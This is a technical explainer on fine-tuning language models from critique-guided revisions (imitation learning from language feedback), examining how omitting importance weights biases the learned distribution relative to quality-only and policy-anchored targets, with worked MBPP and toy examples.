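# Training on critique-guided revisions: importance weights, bias, and outputs the model cannot reach alone

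## How does a model learn from critiques it will not have when it is used?

A large language model is a program that takes a question or an instruction (the prompt) and generates an answer in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Developers adapt an existing model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means showing it example answers and adjusting its internal numbers (its parameters) to make answers like the examples more probable. People can write the examples by hand, but this is slow. Developers can also let the model attempt an answer, tell it what is wrong, and use the corrected attempt as the example.

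In training on critique-guided revisions, a model writes a draft, and a person, or sometimes a model, writes a free-form critique of what is wrong with it. Given the draft and the critique, a model then writes a revised version, called the refinement. Developers fine-tune the original model to produce the refinement from the prompt alone. Users of the finished model will not supply critiques, so any improvement from the critiques has to appear in its first answer.

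Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using 100 human-written critiques. Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used it as the first stage in training a harmless assistant, and had the model criticise its own answers under a short list of principles. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) and its companion paper, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), named the method imitation learning from language feedback (ILF) and derived it from probability theory. Many related methods appeared in 2026 under the name self-distillation, which means training a model without extra context to match the same model with extra context. *What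 Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* came out in September 2026 and *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation* in October.

### One program, from draft to training pair

Chen and colleagues took their tasks from Mostly Basic Python Problems (MBPP), a collection of 974 short programming exercises for entry-level coders. One exercise asks for a function that returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The prompt, c, contains this instruction and one worked example, in which the list 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7 should give 37.

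The draft, x0, sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. It gives the right answer, 7 + 10 + 20, on the worked example, but on the list −5, 0, 3, 4, 10 it returns −2 instead of 17. In the critique, f, a human annotator pointed out that the code adds the three smallest numbers instead of the three smallest positive ones, and that it has to ignore negatives and zero. The refinement, x1, is the same code with one new line, which removes zero and negative numbers before the sort.

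Revision can fail, so a selection step follows. For code, Chen and colleagues ran each refinement against the exercise's unit tests, small automatic checks that compare the function's output with known answers, and kept only refinements that passed them all. Summaries have no unit tests, so in 2022 Scheurer and colleagues sampled 20 refinements of each draft and picked the one whose embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) was closest to the critique's embedding. In 2023 Scheurer and colleagues sampled five, used a language model to judge whether each refinement incorporated the critique, and kept the one that received the most confident "yes".

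Developers delete the draft and the critique from the input, so each fine-tuning example is the pair (c, x1). Chen and colleagues, for example, trained two copies of the 6.1-billion-parameter model CodeGen-Mono. They gave the first copy the exercise, the faulty program and the critique, trained it to write the repair, and used it only to produce refinements. They gave the second copy, the one meant for use, the exercise alone and trained it to write 78 of the repaired programs that had passed the tests.

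Once the critique is deleted, a training pair looks like any other question with a good answer. A revised answer has the same format as a first answer, so Bai and colleagues could critique and revise it again several times before fine-tuning on the last version. Nothing in the pair shows that the extra line of code came from a critique. In the MBPP exercise this matters little, because the prompt contains the word "positive" and a more careful first attempt would have included the line. But if a critique supplies a fact that the prompt lacks, deleting the critique removes the only source of that fact.

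### What fine-tuning does to a probability distribution

A model may give different answers to the same prompt because it assigns a probability to every possible text and draws its answer according to those probabilities. The probability of output x given the prompt c is written π(x|c). This distribution is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and here it always refers to the model answering from the prompt alone.

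The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Such products are extremely small, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Fine-tuning on the pair (c, x1) changes the parameters to increase this log-likelihood, log π(x1|c). The probabilities of all texts given c add up to one, so the total probability of the other texts goes down.

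Suppose now that the training texts for a prompt come from some distribution p. Over many examples, fine-tuning maximises the average Σ p(x) log π(x|c), and the policy that does best by this measure is p itself. The standard measure of how far the policy still is from p is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖π) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / π(x|c)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The logarithm of the ratio splits into log p(x), which training cannot change, and −log π(x|c). Maximising the average log-likelihood is therefore equivalent to minimising the divergence.

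The order of the arguments matters. Forward KL, KL(p‖π), averages over texts from p and becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to something that p produces often. Reverse KL, KL(π‖p), averages over the policy's own texts and becomes large if the policy often produces things that are very rare under p. A policy that can match p exactly brings both to zero. Otherwise, minimising each one gives a different compromise. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with a distribution p with two separate peaks and a learner limited to a single bell curve. Minimising forward KL spreads the curve over both peaks and the gap between them, where p has little probability. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on only one peak. Fine-tuning on texts sampled from p corresponds to minimising forward KL.

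### Correcting for the wrong die

All this assumes that the examples come from the distribution the model is meant to learn. Importance sampling is a standard correction when they come from a different one.

Someone who has only a loaded die can still estimate the average roll of a fair one. Suppose the loaded die lands on six half the time and on each other face one time in ten. It averages 4.5, while a fair die averages 3.5, and rolling it more times won't remove the difference. The person can correct for this by weighting each roll by its probability on the fair die divided by its probability on the loaded die. A six gets a weight of 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3, and any other face gets 1/6 divided by 1/10, or 5/3. If ten rolls come out as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and five sixes, their unweighted total is 45. With the weights, the five low rolls contribute 15 × 5/3 = 25 and the sixes contribute 30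 × 1/3 = 10, for a total of 35 and an average of 3.5.

The fair die is the target distribution, p\*, and the loaded die is the proposal distribution, q, the one that can actually supply samples. The importance weight is w(x) = p\*(x)/q(x). For any quantity g(x) that one wants to average,

Σ p\*(x) g(x) = Σ q(x) w(x) g(x)

because q cancels on the right-hand side. The weighted average is therefore unbiased, which means that it is correct on average over repeated samples.

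The cancellation fails where q is zero. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the safe rule that q(x) must be positive wherever p\*(x) is positive. This is called the support condition, because a distribution's support is the set of outcomes to which it gives positive probability. If the loaded die never lands on six, no weight can make up for the missing sixes, and the weighted average tends to 2.5 as the number of rolls grows. Outcomes that occur under q but never under p\* only waste samples, because they receive a weight of zero.

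Often the weights are known only up to a common factor. Suppose the owner of the die knows only that a low roll should count five times as much as a six. The owner can then use the weights 5 and 1, and divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rolls. For the same ten rolls this gives (5 × 15 + 1 × 30) / (25 + 5), which is again 3.5, because any common factor cancels. Weights used this way are called self-normalised. A course text from the University of Arizona, *Importance sampling*, notes that the estimate is slightly biased in a finite sample but converges to the right value as the sample grows. Self-normalisation does not correct the error when the support condition is violated. With the die that never lands on six, the estimate tends to 3 rather than 3.5.

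Unequal weights also reduce precision. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same precision. For the ten rolls it is about seven, but it can be a much smaller fraction of the sample. When Owen estimated the probability that a software project planned for 15 days takes more than 70, he drew 10,000 samples and got an effective sample size of 4.9, with 43% of the weight on a single sample. He also cites a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) that the number of samples needed grows roughly as exp(KL(p\*‖q)). The divergence for the die is only 0.24, so few samples are needed. For texts, divergence adds up token by token. An average of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over a 200-token program, and exp(10) is about 22,000.

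### Refinements as samples from a proposal

The two ILF papers of 2023 apply this scheme to training. They begin with a reward, R, which is a number for the quality of an output. For code, Chen and colleagues set it to 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 if it does not. The target distribution gives each output a probability proportional to its exponentiated reward:

p\*(x|c) ∝ exp(βR(x,c))

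The constant β controls how strongly the target favours better outputs. With β = 3, each program that passes is about 20 times as probable as each program that fails. Turning these proportions into probabilities would require summing over every possible text, and there is no practical way to sample from p\* directly.

Refinements stand in for samples from the target distribution p\*. The proposal distribution q(x1|c) is the distribution of final texts produced by repeating the process of draft, critique and revision many times on the same prompt. Chen and colleagues include the unit-test filter in q, while Scheurer and colleagues (2023) define q before selection. Under either definition, importance sampling requires weighting each refinement in the fine-tuning objective by w = p\*(x1|c)/q(x1|c). In practice, ILF gives every selected refinement the same weight.

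Equal weights would be harmless if q and p\* were the same distribution, but there is little reason to expect that. Someone who revises the faulty MBPP draft will probably insert a line before the sort, since that is the smallest change that works. A program that finds the three numbers another way passes the same tests and has the same probability under p\*, but it will seldom appear among the refinements. Correct weights would make this rare program count for more when it appears. With equal weights, fine-tuning teaches the policy the reviser's habits along with the correction.

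Training data are on-policy when they come from the current policy and off-policy when they come from any other distribution. Song and Zheng point out that even an earlier version of the same model counts as another distribution. A refinement is off-policy even if the current model wrote it, because the model had a draft and a critique in its input, and π(x|c) is its output distribution without them.

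Being off-policy matters because the model learns during fine-tuning to continue text that a reviser wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Song and Zheng trace the concern to work on imitation learning by Ross and colleagues (2011), who showed that a small error rate ε on an expert's path can lead, in the worst case, to a total error of order εT² over T steps, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total error. In the MBPP exercise, suppose that every refinement removes the negative numbers first and then sorts. If the policy sorts first, none of its training examples covers what should come next, although removing the negative numbers at that point would still give the right sum.

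## What does the original derivation assume about the importance weights?

Importance sampling weights every refinement, but ILF trains on its selected refinements without weights. In their 2023 paper on summarisation, Scheurer and colleagues derive this unweighted training from importance sampling by assuming that q is constant, replacing the reward with a score for following the critique, and letting β go to infinity.

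### From the target to a weighted sum

The derivation starts from the quality-only target, p\*(x1|c) ∝ exp(βR(x1,c)), and sets out to minimise KL(p\*‖π), averaged over prompts. For each prompt this means maximising

Σ p\*(x1|c) log π(x1|c)

Since they can neither compute this sum nor sample from p\*, Scheurer and colleagues multiply and divide by q and estimate the result from N refinements:

Σ q(x1|c) [p\*(x1|c)/q(x1|c)] log π(x1|c) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ log π(x1ⁱ|c), with wᵢ = p\*(x1ⁱ|c)/q(x1ⁱ|c)

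The argument so far is sound if the support condition holds. The people who write critiques know what a good output looks like, even though they cannot write R down as a formula, so their critiques should bring q closer to p\* and make the weights more equal.

The sampling procedure determines q:

q(x1|c) = Σ π(x0|c) p(f|c,x0) π(x1|c,x0,f), summed over all drafts x0 and critiques f

The factors are the probability that the policy writes the draft, the probability that a person writes this critique in response, and the probability that the feedback-conditioned policy (a model given the prompt, draft and critique) then writes x1. In the summarisation experiments, the first factor came from a different model than the one being trained. Scheurer and colleagues took drafts and refinements from FeedME, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, but fine-tuned the original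 GPT-3 because OpenAI did not allow customers to fine-tune FeedME.

Sampling from q only requires running the procedure, but evaluating q for a given refinement is much harder. The repaired MBPP program could have come from a draft with a different bug, or from the same draft and a differently worded critique, and q sums the probabilities of all these routes. A training record contains only one route, and even for that one, nobody can calculate how likely an annotator was to write exactly that critique. The last factor is an ordinary model probability and can be computed, which matters for attempts to restore the weights.

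### Equally probable or equally good?

Scheurer and colleagues can sample from q but not evaluate it, so they assume that q(x1ⁱ|c) is constant. They add that this implies their samples are "all equally good due to the high quality of human feedback". But assuming that samples are equally probable is different from assuming that they are equally good, and the two assumptions lead to different weights.

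If the refinements are equally probable under q, the denominators are the same and cancel when the weights are normalised:

wᵢ = exp(βRᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βRⱼ)

If the reviser is equally likely to write each refinement, better refinements count for more. If the refinements are equally good, the numerators are the same and the weights are proportional to 1/q(x1ⁱ|c), so refinements that the reviser seldom writes count for more. The two claims together make the weights equal, but neither does so alone, and neither implies the other. For instance, the usual one-line repair of the MBPP program and a rarer solution are equally good but not equally probable.

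The algorithm treats the refinements as equally probable, but not as equally good. It scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one, which would be pointless if their quality were equal. The experiments also show a difference in quality, since human judges preferred the selected refinement to a randomly chosen one 56% of the time.

A constant q is impossible if taken literally, because infinitely many texts cannot all have the same positive probability. For the normalised weights, it is enough that q has the same value for the few refinements being compared for one prompt. Even this is implausible, because a text's probability is a product over its tokens. If two refinements of the same draft, given the same critique, differ only in that one has ten extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, the longer one is about nine times less probable. High-quality critiques do not solve this, because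 they move probability from bad outputs to good ones without spreading it evenly among the good ones. A precise critique probably makes the spread less even, since it points the reviser to one particular repair.

At a finite β one can work out exactly what the assumption costs. Suppose someone draws more and more independent refinements from q and weights them by exp(βRᵢ) alone. The weighted average then converges to an average under the distribution proportional to

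q(x1|c) exp(βR(x1,c))

The weights lack the denominator that would have cancelled q, so an output that is ten times as common among the refinements as an equally good alternative is still ten times as common after weighting.

The algorithm also departs from the formula by generating all N refinements from one draft and one critique. The formula requires N draws from q, each with a new draft and a new critique. Selecting among the refinements can reject a poor revision, but it can't remove what they all inherit from the shared draft and critique.

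### A score for following the critique

Weights proportional to exp(βR) still require a reward. No formula exists for the quality of a summary, so Scheurer and colleagues replace R(x1,c) with R(x1,c,x0,f), which also takes the draft x0 and the critique f. They ask the language model whether the refinement x1 incorporates the critique, and the reward is its probability of answering "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". They argue that quality does not depend on the draft or the critique but is easier to assess with both in view.

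A summary is good or bad regardless of its history, but one that incorporates a critique is not necessarily good. The annotators were told to address only the most important shortcoming of each draft, and a refinement can fix that one and misstate something else. In 92% of the training samples, the annotators reported that their critique covered every important shortcoming, which reduces the problem for faults in the draft but not for faults that the revision introduces. The score was also a fairly weak guide to quality. Choosing among the five refinements by score beat a random choice 56% of the time, while choosing the longest did so 65% of the time.

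Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024) combined the two ILF papers into one journal article, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, and tried to justify the replacement formally. They define R(x1,c) as the probability that x1 is a high-quality summary of the post c, then also condition on the draft x0 and the critique f. This is valid if the draft and critique carry no further information about quality once the summary and post are known. However, they state the assumption as quality, refinement and post being independent of each other given the draft and critique, which would give every refinement of a draft the same score. This slip is easy to correct, but there is a larger gap in the next line, where they approximate the probability of high quality by the probability of a "Yes" to the question about the critique.

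### What happens when β goes to infinity

As β grows, the refinement with the highest score gets a larger share of the normalised weight. Suppose five refinements score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The best one gets 26% of the weight with β = 1, 70% with β = 10 and more than 99.99% with β = 100. Scheurer and colleagues let β go to infinity, so that the best refinement for each prompt, x1\*, has weight one and the rest have weight zero. The objective becomes the average of log π(x1\*|c), and maximising it is ordinary fine-tuning on the best of N refinements.

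In this limit the constant-q assumption no longer affects which refinement wins. With the full weights, exp(βRᵢ)/q(x1ⁱ|c), the factor 1/q stays fixed while the differences in exp(βR) grow without bound, so the highest score takes all the weight whatever the values of q, barring ties. The estimate is still not correct, because the number of samples has to grow as the target sharpens, and here it stays at five. The proposal still determines which refinements are available to compare. Each draw produces a given text x with probability q(x|c), so the probability that x is the winner of N draws is at most N times q(x|c). With five refinements, selection can make an output at most five times as common in the training data as it was among the refinements, whereas the ratio p\*/q can be arbitrarily large. If the reviser writes an excellent summary once in ten thousand attempts, that summary will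 be selected less than once in two thousand times, even if the target gives it a probability of one half.

The limit also weakens a contrast that Scheurer and colleagues draw with reinforcement learning. They say that the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest reward, while ILF produces a distribution of high-quality outputs from which users can draw a diverse set. But when β is infinite, p\* puts all its probability on the outputs with the maximum reward. If only one output has that reward, the target has no diversity, and any variety in the training data comes from the drafts, the critiques and the reviser.

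### The variational version

In an appendix to the same paper, Scheurer and colleagues derive ILF a second time, as Bayesian inference. They introduce a variable for whether an output is high quality by human standards. The policy writes x1 with probability π(x1|c), and that output is good with probability p(good|c,x1). The aim is to maximise log p(good|c), the log-probability that the policy's output is good.

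They approach this through a lower bound that holds for any distribution q:

F(π,q) = Σ q(x1|c) log [π(x1|c) p(good|c,x1) / q(x1|c)] ≤ log p(good|c)

The method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The E-step holds the policy fixed and chooses q to make F as large as possible. The M-step holds q fixed and updates the policy. The difference between log p(good|c) and F is exactly KL(q‖p(x1|good,c)), so the best q is the distribution of the policy's outputs given that they are good. By Bayes' rule this is

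p(x1|good,c) = π(x1|c) p(good|c,x1) / p(good|c)

The appendix assumes that the probability of high quality is proportional to exp(R/β), where β is a temperature. The main text instead multiplies the reward by β. With that convention, the exact E-step gives q ∝ π(x1|c) exp(βR(x1,c)). Because q includes the policy's own probability as a factor, a good output that the policy almost never writes remains rare under q.

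Scheurer and colleagues do not use this q. They bring in the draft and the critique by what they call the sum rule, and arrive at

q(x1|c) ∝ Σ π(x0|c) p(f|c,x0) π(x1|c,x0,f) exp(βR(x1,c,x0,f)), summed over x0 and f

The sum rule lets us introduce extra variables and sum over them, as long as the sum equals the original probability. Without the reward factor, the sum here would have to equal π(x1|c), the probability that the policy writes x1 with no critique. Instead, it equals the probability that the whole process of draft, critique and revision ends in x1, so this substitution removes the policy's own probability from the derivation. The method depends on these two distributions being different, because if critiques didn't change the distribution of outputs, there would be nothing to learn from them.

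Defining the model over the whole process of draft, critique and revision would make the E-step correct, but it would change the M-step. The joint probability of that process contains π(x0|c) and π(x1|c,x0,f) but not π(x1|c), so maximising the bound would train the model to write drafts that lead to good revisions and to revise well when given a critique. It would not train the model to write the refinement as its first answer, which is the purpose of ILF.

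With the original model, the M-step is fine. For any q, the part of F that depends on the policy is Σ q(x1|c) log π(x1|c), so the update is fine-tuning on samples from q. But the substitution removes the guarantee that usually comes with EM. After an exact E-step, F equals log p(good|c), so an M-step that raises F must also raise the probability of a good answer. With another q, F starts below log p(good|c) and can rise without making a good answer more likely. The appendix argues instead that refinements tend to be better than drafts, because the draft is already reasonable and the critique is informative. This is a good reason to expect training on refinements to help, but it does not show that refinements follow the posterior distribution.

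### Two targets and their weights

Scheurer and colleagues present the appendix as evidence of a correspondence between ILF and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons of outputs and then train the policy to earn a high reward. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the policy as it was before this training. If π is the original policy and π′ the one in training, the objective is

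E[R(x,c)] − (1/β) KL(π′‖π), with the average over outputs of π′

Collecting the terms turns this into −(1/β) KL(π′‖p\*) plus a constant, where

p\*(x|c) ∝ π(x|c) exp(βR(x,c))

The best policy is therefore p\* itself, the policy-anchored target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed that this kind of training is a form of Bayesian inference, in which the original policy is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and p\* is the posterior. The exact E-step in the appendix gives the same distribution, so the correspondence with RLHF holds for the model Scheurer and colleagues wrote down. It does not hold for the refinement process they used in its place, or for the main text, whose target has no factor π(x|c). The paper's two derivations thus start from different targets but end in the same algorithm.

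With refinements from q, the correct weights up to a common factor are

- quality-only target: w ∝ exp(βR(x1,c)) / q(x1|c)
- policy-anchored target: w ∝ π(x1|c) exp(βR(x1,c)) / q(x1|c)

The additional factor π(x1|c) is easy to compute, since it is the policy's probability for a known text. The denominator is the same for both targets and equally hard to evaluate, but leaving it out requires a different assumption for each. The quality-only target requires q to be constant over the samples, while the policy-anchored target requires q to be proportional to π, so that among outputs of equal reward, the reviser's relative probabilities match the policy's.

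The quality-only target p\* is not a probability distribution if texts can be any length. With rewards between 0 and 1, exp(βR) is at least 1 for every text, so its sum over all texts is infinite. A length limit makes the sum finite, but most of the probability still goes to gibberish unless β is very large. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10²²⁵ texts of 48 tokens, the maximum length for the summaries, and nearly all of them are gibberish. A perfect summary is at most exp(β) times as probable as a piece of gibberish, so β has to be in the hundreds before good summaries hold most of the probability. Even with an infinite β, a correct program followed by a comment of ten random tokens is as probable as the same program without it, and there are about 10⁴⁷ such comments, so a policy that matched this target would nearly always add junk.

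The policy-anchored target avoids this because the policy gives junk almost no probability. The reviser in ILF has a similar effect, since people and language models seldom write random comments. Leaving out the weights therefore also protects the policy from a target that nobody would want in full. But the policy-anchored target keeps good outputs rare if they were rare before, and developers often collect critiques to obtain outputs that the policy hardly ever produces.

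### Programs that pass the tests

In the code version of 2023, Chen and colleagues build a second filter into q besides the one for refinements that pass. The draft must fail the unit tests:

q(x1|c) ∝ Σ π(x0|c) [x0 fails] p(f|c,x0) π(x1|c,x0,f) [x1 passes], summed over x0 and f

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every refinement that survives has R = 1, so all of them have the same probability under the quality-only target. They are equal in quality by construction, at least as far as the tests can measure it, which was not true of the summaries. Among passing programs, the remaining weight is 1/q(x1|c) for the quality-only target and π(x1|c)/q(x1|c) for the policy-anchored one. Since β has cancelled, taking it to infinity does not help choose between them.

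An invented case shows how much can remain. Suppose only three programs solve the MBPP exercise about the three lowest positive numbers, and the policy and the reviser produce them in the proportions below. The quality-only target gives each program a probability of one third, and the policy-anchored target follows the policy's column.

| Passing program | Share under the policy | Share among refinements | Weight, quality-only | Weight, policy-anchored |
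|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove non-positive numbers, then sort | 30% | 80% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Sort, then remove non-positive numbers | 60% | 15% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Search for the three numbers without sorting | 10% | 5% | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Both targets reduce the weight of the program the reviser is most likely to produce, but they differ in which other program's weight they increase most. Someone who wants to restore the weights therefore has to choose a target first.

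Chen and colleagues include the ratio p\*/q in their objective and say that it gives more weight to better programs. They do not compute the ratio in their derivation or explain why it could be left out. They point out that the filtered q is guaranteed to put more probability on correct programs than the policy does. This is true whenever the policy makes mistakes, because the filter removes every incorrect refinement. But the guarantee does not determine how q divides its probability among the correct programs.

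The data collection method makes an even division very unlikely. Annotators were asked to choose a failing program that looked easy to correct, describe the fault, and repair it with as few edits as possible. Annotations were discarded if the repair changed the program by half its length or more. The model that wrote the refinements learned from such repairs, so it probably favoured programs that stay close to the draft. The formula for q includes neither the choice of an easy draft nor the limit on edits.

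Chen and colleagues report that when several refinements of a program passed the tests, they picked one at random for training. A random pick reproduces the proportions in which the reviser wrote the programs. To correct for q, they would have had to pick each program with probability proportional to its importance weight.

### Does the 2024 version change the argument?

The journal article uses one derivation for both code and summaries, and its wording is more careful. Chen and colleagues now assume that q is "relatively constant", and they no longer say that the samples are equally good. They still justify the assumption by the high quality of human feedback, which has no bearing on whether good refinements are equally probable. The assumption now also covers the code experiments. Their equal weights would be correct if q were constant, but a constant q is hard to reconcile with the instruction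 to make minimal edits.

They also give a new reason for letting β go to infinity, which is that they sample at low temperatures. The sampling temperature sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities before it draws each token. It changes the proposal q, whereas β belongs to the target, so a low temperature cannot make β large. A low temperature would also undermine the other assumption, because sharpening raises the probability of outputs that were already common. The temperatures were not low in any case, since Chen and colleagues sampled the refined summaries at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unsharpened, and the refined programs at 0.8.

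The paper's conclusion describes ILF as "theoretically justified" because it minimises the KL divergence between the policy and the target. Fine-tuning does minimise a forward KL divergence, but its first argument is the distribution of the selected refinements, which matches the target only if the omitted weights were equal. The paper also calls the training signal on-policy. In the code experiments, this is true of the drafts, which the policy wrote and whose bugs the critiques address, but not of the refinements, which are the only outputs the policy learns to write.

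## What does the model learn when the weights are left out?

Fine-tuning pulls the policy towards the distribution of its examples. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the result of unweighted training therefore depends only on which refinements the reviser writes and which of them are selected.

### The filtered refinement distribution

Let q(x1|c) be the distribution of refinements before any filter, and let R be 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Fine-tuning on the refinements that pass the filter maximises

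Σ q(x1|c) R(x1,c) log π(x1|c)

and the policy with the highest value is

q⁺(x1|c) = q(x1|c) R(x1,c) / Σ q(x|c) R(x,c), with the sum over all outputs x

This is the refinement distribution with the wrong outputs removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the more general result that fine-tuning weighted by a positive reward fits the policy to a distribution proportional to the data distribution times the reward. The formula contains neither the target p\* nor β, and the old policy matters only through its influence on q.

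The best-of-N selection used for summaries changes only the factor for quality. If the refinements are independent and there are no ties, it selects a text x1 with probability N q(x1|c) u^(N − 1), where u is the chance that one other refinement scores lower than x1.

### An example with four outputs

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A is wrong, and B, C and D are right. The policy usually writes A, and when it is right it usually writes B. The reviser, which sees the critique, usually writes D. The table gives both targets in the limit of large β, where wrong outputs have zero probability.

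| Output | Policy | Refinements | Learned without weights | Policy-anchored target | Quality-only target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.225 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.025 | 0.33 |

Without weights, the policy learns to write D two-thirds of the time, twice as often as under the quality-only target and about 27 times as often as under the policy-anchored one. The probability of B falls from 0.30 to 0.22, even though B is correct.

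Dividing each target column by the unweighted column gives the importance weights. On average, 90 of 100 refinements pass the filter, and the weights redistribute those 90 as follows.

| Output | Accepted refinements | Policy-anchored weight | Weighted count | Quality-only weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20 | 3.375 | 67.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| C | 10 | 2.025 | 20.25 | 3 | 30 |
| D | 60 | 0.0375 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 30 |

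The weighted counts add up to 90 in both cases. Dividing by 90 gives 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025 for the policy-anchored target and one third each for the quality-only target, so the weights recover both targets exactly. The policy-anchored target requires each D to count one ninetieth as much as each B.

### How this differs from reinforcement learning

Each training step moves the parameters along a gradient. For a single output x, the gradient ∇log π(x|c) is the direction in which its log-probability rises fastest. Unweighted fine-tuning on refinements and the standard policy gradient of reinforcement learning both average this direction over right outputs:

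- refinements: E_q[R ∇log π(x1|c)]
- policy gradient: E_π[R ∇log π(x|c)]

The policy gradient is the direction in which the probability of a right answer rises fastest. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) get the policy gradient from the expression for refinements by multiplying each refinement's term by a weight, provided the support condition holds. The weight is the policy's probability of producing the refinement without the critique, divided by its probability of producing it with the critique. The paper calls the unweighted expression rejection sampling and traces it to Scheurer and colleagues.

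Wrong outputs contribute nothing to either average, and A loses probability only because the others gain it. The two averages differ in how often each right output appears. At the start of training, B accounts for 75% of the terms in the policy gradient and D for 2.5%. Among refinements, B accounts for 22% and D for 67%.

The two procedures also stop changing the policy at different points. The average over refinements is zero when the policy equals q⁺. The policy gradient is zero as soon as every answer is right, however the policy divides its probability among B, C and D. Policy gradient training tends to favour B, because outputs that are already common receive more of the updates. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of narrowing to maximising average reward, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current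 probability. The policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their reward, which in the example means one third each. With a KL penalty, the optimum is instead the policy-anchored target, in which equally good outputs keep their old ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives this optimum. Both target columns in the table therefore correspond to a form of reinforcement learning, while the unweighted column has the reviser's proportions.

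### Does the omission cost any reward?

Training raises the policy's accuracy in the example from 40% to 100%, whether it learns q⁺ or either target. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, prove something similar for a family of reinforcement learning algorithms with right-or-wrong rewards. Each algorithm maximises an increasing function of the probability of a right answer, and a flexible enough model reaches the maximum by putting all its probability on right answers, however it divides that probability among them. On this prompt, leaving out the weights does not reduce the reward once training has converged.

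Before convergence there can be a cost, because likelihood and success rate are different measures. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) relates them through the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u. With u equal to π(x1|c)/q(x1|c), it gives

probability of a right answer ≥ Σ q(x1|c) R(x1,c) [1 + log(π(x1|c)/q(x1|c))]

On the right-hand side, only the fine-tuning objective depends on the policy, so fine-tuning raises a lower bound on the success rate. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits Qin and Springenberg (2025) with observing that this bound loosens as the model moves away from the reference policy, here the source of the data. A policy trained on refinements starts far from that source, so the bound is loose from the beginning.

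In the example, a policy equal to q⁺ has a bound of 0.995 and a true success rate of 1. A policy equal to the policy-anchored target is also always right, but its bound is −0.66 because it seldom writes D. A policy that writes A half the time and otherwise follows the reviser's proportions is wrong half the time, yet its bound is 0.37. Fine-tuning maximises the bound, so it favours this policy over the policy-anchored target. A model that can match q⁺ exactly will still always be right. A small model, or one whose training stops early, may imitate the reviser more closely but be right less often.

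### When the proportions matter

Even after full convergence, the division among B, C and D can matter for other prompts. D may have been right only because the critique supplied a fact missing from the prompt. The policy can memorise D for this prompt, but on a new one it would have to guess the corresponding fact.

D may also reflect a general habit, such as patching a program instead of rewriting it. Since the same parameters produce the answers to all prompts, training on D can make the habit more common on all of them. Suppose that answers like D are right on 60% of new prompts, answers like B or C are right on 90%, and the policy uses each kind in the proportions it learned. It is then right on 70% of new prompts without weights, 80% with the quality-only weights and 89% with the policy-anchored weights. If answers like D are instead right on 90% and answers like B or C on 60%, the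 policy is right on 80% without weights, 70% with the quality-only weights and 61% with the policy-anchored weights. Leaving out the weights helps in this second case, which may well apply to developers who collect critiques because the policy's usual approach works badly.

Whether leaving out the weights reduces diversity also depends on the target used for comparison. Two independent answers to the prompt are the same 51% of the time without weights, compared with 33% under the quality-only target and 61% under the policy-anchored one. Diversity falls if the reviser's answers are less varied than the target's, which here is true only of the quality-only target.

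Earlier skills are more at risk when the policy has to change more. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 2.76 for q⁺, 1.64 for the quality-only target and 0.92 for the policy-anchored target, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Scheurer and colleagues estimated this divergence for their summarisation models by sampling texts of 64 tokens without a prompt. It was 1.10 after fine-tuning on refinements, 0.83 after fine-tuning on the unrevised drafts and 0.55 after fine-tuning on human summaries. They had expected refinements to change the model less than human summaries. The omitted weights cannot account for all of the shift after training on refinements, because another model, FeedME, wrote both the drafts and the refinements, and training on its drafts already produced three quarters of that shift.

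### When is it harmless to drop the weights?

Equal weights are correct when q⁺ is the same as the target. This requires that the importance weights be constant over the accepted refinements and that the reviser have a nonzero chance of producing each output in the target.

In the example, the reviser would have to write B, C and D equally often to match the quality-only target, or in the policy's ratio of 30 to 9 to 1 to match the policy-anchored target. Developers get the policy's ratio automatically when they skip the critique, sample the policy's first answers and keep the correct ones. In that case q is π, and the filtered probabilities of B, C and D are exactly 0.75, 0.225 and 0.025.

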